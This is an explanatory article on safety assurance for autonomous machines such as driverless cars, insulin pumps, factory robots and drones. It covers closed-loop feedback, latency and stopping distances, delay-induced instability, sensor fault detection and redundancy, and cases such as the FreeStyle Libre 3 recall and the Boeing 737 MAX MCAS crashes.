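# Safety Assurance for Autonomous Machines That Act: Uncertainty, Delay, Sensor Failure and Edge Cases

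## What changes when a machine acts instead of advising?

Safety assurance is the work of showing, with evidence that other people can check, that a machine is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long done this for railway signals, lifts and aircraft. Newer machines are harder to assure because they carry out their own decisions in surroundings that nobody fully controls. A driverless car steers and brakes, and an insulin pump doses a person who may be asleep, without waiting for anyone to agree. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines an autonomous system as software, machines and people that together can take actions with little or no human supervision.

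An autonomous machine works in four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. In a driverless car, cameras and radar first record the scene. Perception software then identifies objects in the recording, such as a cyclist thirty metres ahead who is drifting left. A planner predicts where the cyclist might go and picks a path, and low-level controllers convert the path into brake pressure and steering angle. A moment later the sensors record the scene again, which now reflects the car's new speed and position. Engineers call this a closed loop because the machine measures the results of its own actions and acts again on those measurements.

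Medicine has closed loops too, often with much simpler software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates them. Its *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) describes their parts as a sensor, a control algorithm and an actuator, which delivers the drug, gas or energy. The patient's body completes the loop. A closed-loop anaesthesia machine, for example, measures the anaesthetic in the patient's breath and adjusts the supply accordingly. The body makes control difficult because patients respond differently to the same dose, and one patient's response can change with a meal, a second drug or the progress of a disease.

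An adviser goes through the same stages but stops before the last one. Examples include a program that marks a shadow on a chest X-ray and a glucose monitor that shows a number on a phone. A person receives the output and may check it, act on it or ignore it.

### What the person was doing

When a machine acts for itself, the most obvious loss is a person's check for errors. A nurse who sees an impossibly low blood pressure on the monitor of a patient who is sitting up and chatting will check the cuff before giving a drug. A controller has only the reading, so it can't make that comparison. FDA asks manufacturers to identify cases where clinicians ordinarily rely on a full assessment of the patient but the automated device will use a single measured variable. In those cases, the device may adjust the dose as a clinician would, but without the broader assessment that caught mistakes.

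The person also had some say over timing. A radiologist can let the X-ray program run for another minute. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres every second, and the cyclist keeps moving while the perception software runs. Events outside the machine set the deadline, and a decision that misses it is wrong even if it would have been correct earlier.

A machine that acts can also make mistakes that are hard or impossible to reverse, whereas an adviser's mistake does little harm until somebody acts on it. Injected insulin cannot be removed from the body, only countered with sugar or another drug, which may not work in time, and a collision cannot be countered at all.

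The least intuitive difference is that the machine's actions change what it measures next. Suppose that a patient's true glucose level is *x*, that a faulty sensor reports *x* + *b*, and that a controller adjusts the insulin until the reading equals a target *T*. The system settles where *x* + *b* = *T*, so the true level settles at *x* = *T* − *b*. If the target is 6 millimoles per litre and the sensor reads 4 too low (*b* = −4), a controller working exactly as designed will hold the true level at 10 while the screen shows 6. If the sensor only fed a display, the same error would make the reading wrong but would not itself change the patient's glucose. Real insulin controllers have limits and extra rules that this calculation leaves out, but the direction of the effect is the same.

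Feedback causes a related problem for learned components, the parts whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules. If a lane-keeping program steers slightly too far left, its next input shows the road from that off-centre position. Training data from good drivers contains few such views, so the program's next decision may be worse than the last.

### Why "no answer" is an answer

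A machine that advises can decline to give an answer when its uncertainty is high. An X-ray program, for example, can leave an image unmarked or pass it to a radiologist, and neither action changes the patient's condition. Somebody must then do the work, and a disease may go untreated in the meantime, but the decision returns to a person who can make it.

A moving machine cannot avoid risk by doing nothing. If a car's software issues no new command at 100 kilometres an hour, the car keeps going, slows or stops in its lane, depending on what its designers arranged, and each of those can hurt someone. The Australian regulator TGA describes a medical example in a notice about the CamAPS FX app, which controls an insulin pump from a phone. If a phone's new operating system is incompatible with the app, the app may stop working properly. The pump then delivers a pre-set background rate of insulin,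 and the home screen turns from green to orange or grey.

The background rate is a sensible choice, though it may be too much for someone who has just run ten kilometres and too little for someone with a fever. Delivering no insulin would be worse for most people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make almost none. Without insulin, they begin to burn fat and build up acids called ketones, which can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a potentially fatal condition. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance on a fallback, which is what the machine does when it cannot determine the right action.

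### Hazards, faults and insufficiencies

A hazard is a state of the machine and its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as a car without brakes approaching a busy junction. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Because effort is limited, safety standards use integrity levels to grade how much protection each hazard needs. A higher level requires stricter design, checking and testing.

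IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, sets a numerical failure limit for each of its four safety integrity levels. For a protective function that works continuously, the lowest level allows a dangerous failure rate of between one in a million and one in a hundred thousand per hour. The highest level requires a rate a thousand times lower. ISO 26262, the adaptation for road vehicles, grades hazards from A to D by judgement on three scales: how severe the injury would be, how much of the time the vehicle is in the hazardous situation, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm (controllability).

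The standard accounts for the difference between acting and advising through controllability, the ability of the people involved to avoid harm. For a hazard that could kill and can arise in much of ordinary driving, it assigns level B if almost any driver could easily recover, C if most but not nearly all could, and D if fewer than nine in ten could. Loss of braking on all four wheels is rated D. Removing the driver removes most of this controllability, although other road users can still get out of the way. The same hazard in a car with the same parts may therefore move from B to D.

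Both standards deal with functional safety, which is protection against harm from hardware or software faults, such as a cracked sensor, a short circuit or a programming error. A machine can also be dangerous when no part is faulty. For example, a camera system that recognises pedestrians well may fail to recognise a man carrying a mattress, and an identical replacement or spare would make the same mistake. ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise from such functional insufficiencies, where the design cannot handle the situation. Spare parts and self-tests, the usual protections against faults, do little against these dangers. Learned components make them more common, because no engineer wrote a rule about mattresses that another engineer could read and question.

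The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions, such as place, weather and speed, for which designers built a system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

### One glucose sensor, two uses

The FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus is a small disposable glucose sensor that a person with diabetes wears for up to 15 days. It sends a reading every minute. Some users check the readings on a phone and decide for themselves when to eat and how much insulin to take. *The easy choice for your patients using AID systems*, a brochure from the manufacturer, Abbott, promotes the same sensor for automated insulin delivery, in which a pump adjusts the dose according to the readings. Pharmac, New Zealand's drug-funding agency, also describes the sensor and a pump called the YpsoPump as a closed-loop pair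 in *Dexcom G6 CGM being retired*.

A sensor may report a low glucose level when the true level is high. A person who sees the reading on her phone, and perhaps hears an alarm, may test a drop of blood, find the discrepancy and throw the sensor away. She may also believe the reading, eat something sweet and put off her insulin. With a pump, the controller cuts the insulin automatically, day or night. The wearer can still check the reading, but the controller changes the dose whether or not she does.

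Evidence that a component works in an advisory system therefore does not, by itself, show that it will work in a machine that acts. FDA notes that a sensor accurate enough for a stand-alone device may be inadequate as a component of a closed loop. A person reading a display can look at the trend over an hour, remember eating lunch and discount a strange value. A controller can use only what its designers gave it, and it acts often. FDA's guidance describes how frequency can matter. A clinical study might test a table of dosing rules with one adjustment an hour, and a manufacturer might then build a controller that applies the same table more often. This changes the treatment even though the rules are the same, so the manufacturer has to consider how the faster updates affect the patient.

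### The FreeStyle Libre 3 recall

Abbott (2025) announced in November that some Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give this kind of false low reading, and traced the problem to one production line. This was a fault in the sense used above, since the sensors did not perform as designed. The correction covered about 3 million sensors in the United States alone. Abbott had received 736 reports of severe adverse events worldwide, 57 of them from the United States, and reports of seven deaths, none in the United States. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* counts 860 serious injuries and seven deaths as of 7 January 2026, and places the recall in the agency's most serious class.

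The reported harms are associated with the sensors, but the reports do not prove that a sensor caused each injury. Nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many people wore a defective sensor. In the cases FDA describes, the harm comes through a person's response to the reading: someone sees a low number and eats too much carbohydrate, or skips or delays insulin. Dagens Diabetes' digest of press reports, *Att ha för hög tilltro till teknik kan vara farligt i sig*, includes a similar case in a September 2025 report about a patient with type 1 diabetes in Västerås, Sweden, who ate carbohydrates and sugar because of false lows. The digest's title quotes an official at the Swedish Medical Products Agency as saying that too much trust in technology can be dangerous in itself.

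It is harder to establish whether insulin pumps also played a part, because neither FDA nor Abbott distinguishes reports about people who read a display from reports about people whose pump read the sensor. Abbott's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells users of pumps and connected insulin pens to check their manuals for how to find the sensor's serial number, so the company allowed for the possibility of defective sensors in connected systems. *Recall of FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus CGM sensors (some batches only)* (2025), a notice from New Zealand's regulator, Medsafe, describes only mistaken decisions by people.

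The closest thing to evidence also comes from New Zealand, a few weeks or months later. *Freestyle Libre 3 Plus sensor manufacturing issue*, a notice from the care network Pinnacle Health, describes a national incident response after severe events that included intensive-care admissions with ketoacidosis. It warns that for people who use the YpsoPump with CamAPS, falsely low readings can reduce insulin delivery and lead to very high glucose and ketones while the sensor still reads low. According to Pharmac's *Continuous glucose monitors and insulin pumps*, New Zealand funds the Libre 3 Plus for people with funded access to pumps and funds other sensors for stand-alone use, so many of the roughly 1,800 users whom the health services set out to contact were probably on a pump. But the Pinnacle Health notice does not identify any of the intensive-care patients as a pump user. Pumps plausibly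 contributed to some of the harm, but the public record does not confirm any case.

The recall therefore doesn't show whether the loop is more dangerous than the display, but it does undermine the assumption that a device is safe because it only advises. Pump users may even face both routes to harm at once, since the wearer sees the same false reading that the controller uses and can eat sugar on top of the lost insulin.

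### Time, information and habit

Acting and advising differ by degree, depending on what the person nearby can do. To stop an error, that person needs enough time, information that does not come from the machine, and the habit of using that information. Someone with a glucose sensor usually has enough time, often hours, with or without an insulin pump, while someone supervising a car in traffic may have only a second or two. By these criteria, a pump user who regularly does fingerstick tests is better protected than someone who reads the sensor on a phone and never does them, even though the pump acts and the phone only advises.

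People who use glucose sensors have less independent information to check the readings against than it seems. Abbott sensibly advises a fingerstick test when readings do not match symptoms or expectations. But FDA notes that the sensors are intended to replace blood testing for treatment decisions, so the product lets people give up that check. Symptoms are an uneven substitute because some people who have had diabetes for years no longer feel low blood sugar and have learned, with good reason, to trust the sensor over their own body.

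Habit can lead to automation bias, which FDA defines as users' tendency to give greater belief to information from automation without verifying it. FDA distinguishes this from complacency, in which people monitor a device less often or less carefully because they do not suspect it of error. Automation bias can lead a person to do something wrong because the machine suggested it, as when the patient in Västerås ate sugar, or to miss something because the machine raised no alarm, as when a truly high level goes untreated. Sensible users can make either error, because people learn to stop checking a sensor that is right thousands of times in a row, and checking every reading would defeat the purpose of wearing it.

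The same habits affect warnings about a faulty device. In its November notice, Medsafe told clinicians that they need not contact patients because patients would have received a message in the app. By the time of the incident response, Pinnacle Health reported that not all users appeared to have received or understood the earlier notifications, and health services were contacting users directly. McBeth (2026), in *Connected devices lead Medsafe to rethink safety alerts*, reports that Chris James, a manager at the regulator, later asked how many people would dismiss an alert without looking at it. James also pointed out that problems with sensors that send data to pumps can become very serious very quickly.

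A manufacturer that relies on the user as a safeguard must show that the user provides that protection. FDA cautions that user errors are not always predictable until people use a device in realistic conditions, in a clinic, an operating room or a home. It recommends that clinical studies record what users do when a fault occurs and the device switches to its fallback mode.

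## How does delay create danger?

An autonomous machine always acts on outdated information. It takes time for the camera to record a scene, the software to interpret it, the network to carry a command, and the brake or motor to take effect. Latency is the total time between an event and the machine's physical response. Until it responds, the machine continues what it was already doing.

### Where the time goes

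Engineers track latency with a budget that lists the time each stage may take. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) drew up such a budget at Siemens for a two-legged robot that carries small cubes along a conveyor. The robot has to stop when a light curtain, a row of beams across the open side of the workspace, detects someone stepping in.

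| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 ms |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller runs its program | 15–40 ms |
| Wireless message reaches the robot | usually 30–39 ms, at most 192 ms |
| Robot's computer handles the message | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a stand | 300–1,000 ms |

The mechanical stop takes most of the time, so a faster computer would help this robot very little. The duration of the stop also varies by a factor of three. If the command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step before it can stand still.

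The wireless link is a less obvious problem. Messages usually arrive within 39 milliseconds, but if one goes missing, the robot reacts only after 192 milliseconds, when a watchdog timer runs out. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case total at about 1.1 seconds, which matches the sum of the stages if the link takes 39 milliseconds. Using 192 milliseconds instead raises the total to about 1.27 seconds, and a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers another 25 centimetres in the extra time. When the researchers deliberately cut the connection in twelve trials, the robot took between 0.5 and 1.3 seconds to reach a stable stand.

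An average response time can hide rare, long delays. Suppose that a system responds in 100 milliseconds on average but needs 500 milliseconds once in every thousand decisions. At 20 decisions a second, a slow one occurs about every 50 seconds, and the 999 faster decisions don't protect a person who steps into the machine's path at that moment. Slow decisions may also be more likely in crowded scenes, where the software can have more objects to process and there are more people to hit.

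Delay also depends on when an event falls in the machine's cycle. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) measured this with a camera system that slows a robot arm when a person comes near. The researchers flashed a lamp and timed how long the arm took to slow down. The longest delays came when the lamp flashed just after the camera had taken a picture, because the system had to finish processing that picture and then repeat most of the processing on one that showed the flash. The maximum delay ranged from 305 to 812 milliseconds across four vision models, enough time for a person to walk 0.49 to 1.30 metres.

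Bricher and Müller ran each test for 300 seconds, so a stall that happens once an hour would probably not appear in their figures. As they point out, the functional safety standards call for worst-case times, with margins for hardware faults and uneven communication. ISO 13855 (ISO, 2024), the standard for positioning light curtains and other safeguards, likewise defines response time as a maximum.

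### Stopping distance

For a vehicle, latency turns directly into distance. A car at speed *v* that takes a time *t* to react and then brakes with a constant deceleration *a* travels a distance

*d* = *v*·*t* + *v*²/(2*a*)

before it stops. The first term is the distance at full speed before the brakes take effect, and the second is the braking itself. Take a car at 50 kilometres an hour (13.9 metres per second) on a dry road, where good brakes might achieve 7 metres per second squared. If it reacts in half a second, it travels 6.9 metres before braking and 13.8 metres while braking, or 20.7 metres in all.

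Suppose a child steps out 21 metres ahead. This car stops just short of her. An identical car that takes a full second to react has only about 7 metres left for braking and hits her at roughly 35 kilometres an hour. A braking car loses most of its speed over the last few metres, so the extra half second of delay removes the part of the stop that would have slowed the car most.

The distance a vehicle travels before it starts braking grows in proportion to its speed, while its braking distance grows with the square of its speed. At 100 kilometres an hour, a half-second delay adds 14 metres to a braking distance of 55 metres. Delay therefore makes up a larger share of the stopping distance at low speeds, in streets and car parks where people step out at short range. Designers sometimes add delay on purpose to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had built in a one-second delay for this reason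 in the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

### A robot beside a worker

In a factory, the person moves as well as the machine. Under speed and separation monitoring, a robot slows or stops early enough that it never touches a worker while it is moving. The rule for the necessary distance comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. ISO (2025) has since moved the specification's requirements into ISO 10218-2, the safety standard for industrial robot installations, which has a mandatory annex on separation distance.

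Bricher and Müller reproduce the rule as a sum. It adds the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops, the distance the robot covers while it reacts, and the robot's stopping distance. It then adds an allowance for intrusion, meaning how far a hand can reach past the sensor before the sensor detects it, and allowances for error in the measured positions of person and robot. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* gives a simplified version in one line. With *v*ₕ for the person's speed and *v*ᵣ for the robot's, it comes to

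*S* = (*v*ᵣ + *v*ₕ)·*t*(reaction) + (*v*ᵣ/2 + *v*ₕ)·*t*(stopping) + allowances.

The calculation uses half the robot's initial speed for the stop because that is its average speed as it brakes evenly to zero. The person keeps walking at full speed throughout.

In one example, a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot that moves at 1 metre per second and needs 0.3 seconds to stop. The allowances total 0.2 metres.

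| | Reaction in 0.1 s | Reaction in 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel during reaction and stopping | 0.64 m | 0.96 m |
| Robot's travel during reaction | 0.10 m | 0.30 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Separation distance | 1.09 m | 1.61 m |

Each extra tenth of a second adds 26 centimetres to the gap required, because the robot and the person move that much closer in that time. A factory can recover this space by slowing the robot. At half speed, which also halves its stopping time, the slow-reacting robot needs 1.11 metres, almost the same as the quick-reacting one at full speed. In a tight space, a slow vision system can therefore halve the pace of work.

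The same rule, solved for speed, gives the maximum speed at which a robot may approach a person. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula and applies it to a robot arm with a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking of 2.5 metres per second squared and an allowance of 0.25 metres. If a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, the arm's speed limit is about 1.4 metres per second when they are 2 metres apart, 0.56 at 1 metre and zero at 0.49 metres.

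This caution slows the robot's work, because the rule assumes the person is walking steadily towards the robot. In 15,000 seconds of simulated work, an arm that obeyed the classical limit completed 41 laps of its task, while one that predicted the person's movement from measured acceleration and could swerve out of the way completed 994. But Parma and colleagues warn that a swerving arm can hit fixed equipment or confuse the operator. The comparison also does not show how much of the gain came from prediction and how much from swerving.

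In other respects the rule is not cautious. ISO 13855 leaves out running, jumping and falling, and covers only people aged 14 or over. The 1.6 metres per second is a walking speed, so someone who trips towards the robot may close the gap faster than the calculation assumes.

Better measurements can be worth some extra delay. In Bricher and Müller's tests, the slowest of the four vision models located individual body parts most precisely, which let the robot choose its speed according to which part was close. With that model, the robot finished a screw-tightening task in 22.8 seconds on average, compared with 27.0 with an ordinary laser scanner. A faster but less precise model did equally well on average, though less consistently. The test involved one person and one task.

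How well the rule works in practice depends on whether its numbers are right. Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues (2012), in *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring*, tested an early draft of the rule at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They pushed a wheeled mannequin, tracked by laser scanners, towards a moving robot. Detection took about 0.25 seconds and the robot's reaction another 0.11, partly because the researchers had not tried to speed up the data links. At 0.5 and 1 metre per second, the robot stopped in time. At 2 metres per second, it was still moving when the mannequin came within the distance that counted as contact.

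Szabo and colleagues suggest that errors in the mannequin's measured position might explain the failure. Another possible cause is the formula they print for these trials, in which the braking terms stay fixed at the values for 0.5 metres per second. Those values allow 2.5 centimetres for braking, but the robot needs 40 centimetres at 2 metres per second. If the software used the formula as printed, it triggered the stop too late.

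### When a late correction makes things worse

In a closed loop, delay can also create new errors. Someone under an unfamiliar shower turns the tap towards hot, feels nothing, turns it further, gets scalded, and then turns it too far towards cold. The tap and the person both work properly, but each correction responds to water that left the tap several seconds ago.

The simplest mathematical model is a system that corrects its error *x* at a rate *k*, using the error as it was a time *τ* earlier:

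d*x*/d*t* = −*k*·*x*(*t* − *τ*).

Without delay, the error shrinks steadily for any positive correction rate *k*, and a larger *k* makes it shrink faster. With a delay *τ*, the error dies out only if *kτ* is below π/2, or about 1.57. With a ten-second delay, a shower's temperature settles only if the person corrects at a rate below about 0.16 per second, which means adjusting each second by less than about 16 per cent of the error they feel.

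At the limit of stability, the system swings back and forth forever. A steady oscillation *x* = cos(*ωt*) satisfies the equation only if *ω* = *k* and the delay is a quarter of a cycle, so that *ωτ* = π/2. The limit is therefore *kτ* = π/2 (later multiples exist, but the system is already unstable by then). With a quarter-cycle delay, the correction is strongest just as the error reaches zero, and it pushes the system as far to the other side as it was before. With a stronger correction or a longer delay, each swing is larger than the last.

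A system that must not overshoot has a stricter limit, *kτ* ≤ 1/e, or about 0.37. Under either limit, a loop with twice the delay can respond only half as strongly, so designers cannot make up for delay with bigger corrections.

### Insulin that arrives late

Automated insulin delivery has delays in both glucose sensing and insulin action. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the sensor measures glucose in the fluid between the cells under the skin, where levels lag behind those in the blood. The lag matters most when glucose changes quickly, after a meal or during exercise. Rapid-acting insulin then takes 10 to 15 minutes to start working and peaks after one to two hours.

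If all this acts roughly like a single delay of an hour and a half, the simple model becomes unstable at a correction rate of about 1 per hour. To avoid overshoot, the rate would have to stay below about 0.25 per hour. A real body is more complicated than this model, but overshoot is serious because too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose), and a pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered.

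A naive insulin controller would easily overshoot. It reads a glucose level of 14 millimoles per litre and gives a dose. Fifteen minutes later the reading is still 14, because the insulin has barely started to work, so the controller gives the same dose again, and then a third. Two hours later, all three doses are lowering the glucose together.

Controllers avoid this by tracking insulin on board, an estimate of the insulin already given that has yet to act. If a reading calls for 4 units and 3 units from earlier doses have yet to act, the controller gives only 1. The estimate depends on an assumed curve for how fast the body absorbs insulin, and absorption varies between people and from day to day. Tracking insulin on board also doesn't protect against false glucose readings.

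A PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative) responds to the current error, the accumulated past error and the direction of change, so it acts only after glucose has started to move. Model predictive control instead uses a model of the body to forecast glucose and chooses doses that should keep it near the target. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe a randomised crossover study in which each participant used both. Predictive control kept people within the target range 74.4 per cent of the time, against 63.7 per cent with PID. Five hours after a 65-gram meal that had not been entered into the system, average glucose was 10.0 millimoles per litre with predictive control and 12.2 with PID, and the time spent with glucose too low did not differ significantly.

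Prediction only partly makes up for the delay, since 10 millimoles per litre is still high five hours after a meal. Food starts to raise glucose within minutes, the sensor shows the rise late, and an insulin dose given in response peaks an hour or two after that. Most systems are therefore hybrids that adjust background insulin automatically but rely on the user to announce meals and estimate the carbohydrate, so that a dose can start working no later than the food does. The announcement gives the controller information before any glucose sensor could, but a carbohydrate count does not capture how fat and protein can delay and prolong the rise.

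Faster computing would do little to improve this loop. In a small crossover trial in the same review, a neural network used a sixth of the computation of an established predictive controller and achieved almost the same time in range, 86.1 per cent compared with 87.5 per cent.

Despite the delays, the systems work well by most measures. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues cite a network meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials in people with type 1 diabetes. This method compares treatments across trials that did not all test them against each other. All the hybrid systems reduced the time people spent with low glucose, and rates of severe hypoglycaemia and ketoacidosis were similar. But these emergencies are rare. If ketoacidosis occurs about once per 100 patient-years, a six-month trial with 200 people would have one case on average, far too few to show whether a device doubles the rate.

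### Robots controlled by large models

Some new robot controllers are slow compared with the machines they control. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "pick up the cup", and produces the robot's movements. According to *Threading Optimization for Vision-Language-Action Model Inference in Low-Cost Smart Agricultural Manipulation* (2026), most of these models run 3 to 10 times a second, while industrial robot controllers need new inputs at least 500 times a second.

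Developers compensate for the delay by having the model plan several actions at once, called an action chunk. *VLALagBench* (2026) distinguishes the chunk size, the number of actions the model predicts, from the execution horizon, the number the robot carries out before it switches to a new chunk. For example, a model might predict ten actions, and the robot might perform five, then replace the rest with a plan based on a newer image.

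In the simplest version, the robot alternates between moving and waiting. *vla.cpp* (2026) measured this in a robot arm moving a cup into a basket, controlled by a VLA called SmolVLA. The arm carries out 25 actions in 1.25 seconds, then stands still until the next chunk of actions arrives. Across four computing set-ups, the round trip for a new chunk took between 111 and 3,653 milliseconds. The arm's effective rate fell from 17.7 actions a second on the fastest set-up to 5.0 on the slowest.

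While the arm carries out a chunk, it does not respond to anything new. By the time the last action ends, the image it was based on is about 1.4 seconds old with the fastest set-up and about 4.9 seconds old with the slowest. If the factory robot in the earlier example relied on even the fastest set-up to detect a worker, the separation distance would grow from 1.09 metres to about 4.4 metres. A VLA of this kind may be fast enough to move cups, but it would need a separate, much faster safeguard to protect anyone who reaches into the arm's path.

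To avoid the pauses, a robot can keep moving while the model computes the next chunk. But by the time the chunk arrives, the robot has moved and the scene may have changed. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) measures this delay in control steps of 50 milliseconds, so a model that needs 120 milliseconds delivers its chunk three steps late. *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (2026) notes that the problem is worse in models that build their actions by repeated refinement, because each round adds time.

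A late plan may also not match the movement already under way and make the arm jerk. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by simulating the delay during training. The model receives the actions the robot will carry out during the delay and learns to continue from them. In tests on building boxes and making espresso, the robot worked as well and as fast as with an earlier method that matched the plan to the movement during operation, and it needed less computation. In simulation, the new method did better than the earlier one when delays were long.

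Longer action chunks give the model more time to compute and make the robot's movements smoother, but they also slow its response to unexpected events. Shorter chunks keep the plan up to date, but the robot runs out of actions if the next plan is late. A robot that moves faster but fails more often may achieve less, so *Same Path, Less Time* scores robots on successful attempts relative to time spent, including waiting. According to *VLALagBench*, existing benchmarks offer limited insight into how latency affects success, so how much delay a given task can tolerate remains poorly understood.

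*FutureRTC* (2026) extends planning ahead by predicting what the camera will show when the new chunk begins. It bases this prediction on the old image and the robot's unfinished actions. The prediction can account for the movement of the robot's own arm, but neither input includes a hand that enters after the camera took the image.

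## What happens when a sensor gives a wrong reading?

A controller that responds quickly can still do harm if it acts on a false measurement. Some sensor failures are easy to notice. If a cable breaks or a battery dies, the readings stop, and a timer can raise an alarm when the next reading does not arrive on time.

A sensor that keeps sending believable but false readings is more dangerous than one that stops sending. An altimeter stuck at 60 metres gives the same reading as a working one on a drone hovering at 60 metres. Other faulty sensors are off by a constant amount (bias) or by an amount that changes slowly (drift). In each case, the controller receives a number in the right format at the right time, and nothing in the number shows that it is false. To catch the error, the system has to compare the reading with something else, such as a physical limit, a prediction or another sensor's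 reading.

Software can also make an easily detected sensor failure hard to detect. If a program keeps passing on the last value after a sensor has failed, the controller receives a steady reading. A time stamp or counter on each measurement shows that the value is old.

### Checking a single sensor

The simplest test is a range check, which rejects values that cannot occur, such as a negative glucose level. It catches many broken wires, because a break often pushes the electrical signal to one end of its scale. It misses a glucose reading of 3.5 millimoles per litre when the true level is 9, because 3.5 is a possible level.

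A rate check measures how fast the readings change. An object in free fall takes about 3.7 seconds to drop 66 metres, so if a drone's altitude reading drops from 66 metres to zero in one second, the reading is wrong. But a rate check can miss an error that grows by half a metre per second, because it looks like a normal descent.

To catch slower errors, designers can compare the sensor with a model of the machine. The model predicts what the sensor should show, and the software calculates the difference, called the residual:

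*r* = measured value − predicted value.

Suppose a drone's motion sensors indicate that it has hovered at 66 metres for the last ten seconds, while its altimeter reading has dropped to 61. The residual is 61 − 66 = −5 metres. If the software raises an alarm whenever the residual is more than 3 metres in either direction, it catches this error.

The alarm limit is a compromise. If the residual of a healthy altimeter varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 metre, about 0.27 per cent of good readings fall outside the 3-metre limit, which at ten readings a second causes a false alarm roughly every 37 seconds. Requiring three bad readings in a row cuts this to about one false alarm in two months of flying, but delays the drone's reaction by another 0.2 seconds. Real errors tend to come in runs, so the improvement would be smaller in practice. The model can also be wrong. For example, a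 model of a patient's body will mispredict glucose if the patient eats a biscuit without telling anyone.

### Voting

With two sensors, software can detect a disagreement but often cannot tell which sensor is right. A third sensor allows a majority vote. For measurements such as altitude, designers often use the middle value rather than the average. If three altimeters read 60.1, 59.8 and 0 metres, the middle value is 59.8 metres, while the average is about 40 metres, roughly 20 metres too low.

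The best voting rule depends on which mistake is worse. For example, a drone must cut power to its propellers once it has landed. It will fall if it cuts power in the air, but if it fails to cut power on the ground, the blades will keep spinning near whoever comes to collect it. Suppose each landing sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making either mistake on a given flight, and the sensors' mistakes are independent.

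| Rule for cutting power | Cuts power in the air | Fails to cut power on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Either of two sensors | 1 in 500 | 1 in a million |
| Both of two sensors | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 |
| Any two of three sensors | 3 in a million | 3 in a million |

A third sensor lets designers protect against both mistakes at once. However, all the figures in the last three rows depend on the assumption that the sensors' errors are independent.

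### When sensors fail together

Suppose that each of two sensors fails on average once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100 million. Now suppose that 5 per cent of failures have a cause that takes out both sensors. Engineers call this share the beta factor, *β*. With *p* for the chance that one sensor fails in an hour, the chance of losing both is about

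*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

The first term is 0.05 × 1/10,000, or 5 in a million. The second is about 0.009 in a million, which is negligible. The pair is therefore about 500 times more likely to fail than first estimated. Under IEC 61508, the first estimate is at the edge of the range for the highest integrity level, and the corrected one is in the range for the lowest.

Adding more sensors of the same kind barely helps. With three sensors and a two-of-three vote, independent failures contribute 0.03 in a million to the probability of system failure, while common-cause failures still contribute about 5 in a million. Reducing the fraction of sensor failures that have a common cause from 5 per cent to 1 per cent cuts the probability of system failure to about a fifth.

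The figure of 1 in 100 million also assumes that somebody notices a failed sensor within the hour. An untested backup may already have failed when the machine needs it. If a failure can stay hidden for 1,000 hours, each sensor has roughly a 1 in 10 chance of failing in that time, and the chance that both fail is about 1 in 100. That averages 1 in 100,000 per hour, even without any common cause.

A sensor and its backup can both fail because of a shared power supply, the same software error, the same bad weather or the same maintenance mistake. Amazon, which runs the Prime Air drone delivery service, says its engineers remove such causes from a design, for example a single power source that feeds both a component and its backup.

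Using sensors that measure the same quantity by different physical principles gives stronger protection. A lidar measures height by timing laser light reflected from the ground, and dust or rain can scatter the light. A barometric altimeter infers height from air pressure, which is about 8 hectopascals lower at 66 metres than on the ground. Dust hardly affects the altimeter, but a change in the weather does.

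When two sensors measure the same thing, somebody or something still has to compare their readings. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that an Army helicopter's barometric altimeter gave its crew a misleading reading before a midair collision over Washington in January 2025. The helicopter's radio altimeter, which times a radio echo from the ground, correctly read 278 feet. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, cited the Army's failure to make pilots aware of barometric altimeter errors, which led the crew to fly above the route's maximum altitude.

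### Acting on one false reading

In two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, automation acted on a false reading from a single sensor. A flight-control function called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. In October 2018, the sensor in use on a Lion Air flight read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after another false reading. Boeing's revised software compares both sensors, disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, and stops it from pushing repeatedly in response to one high reading.

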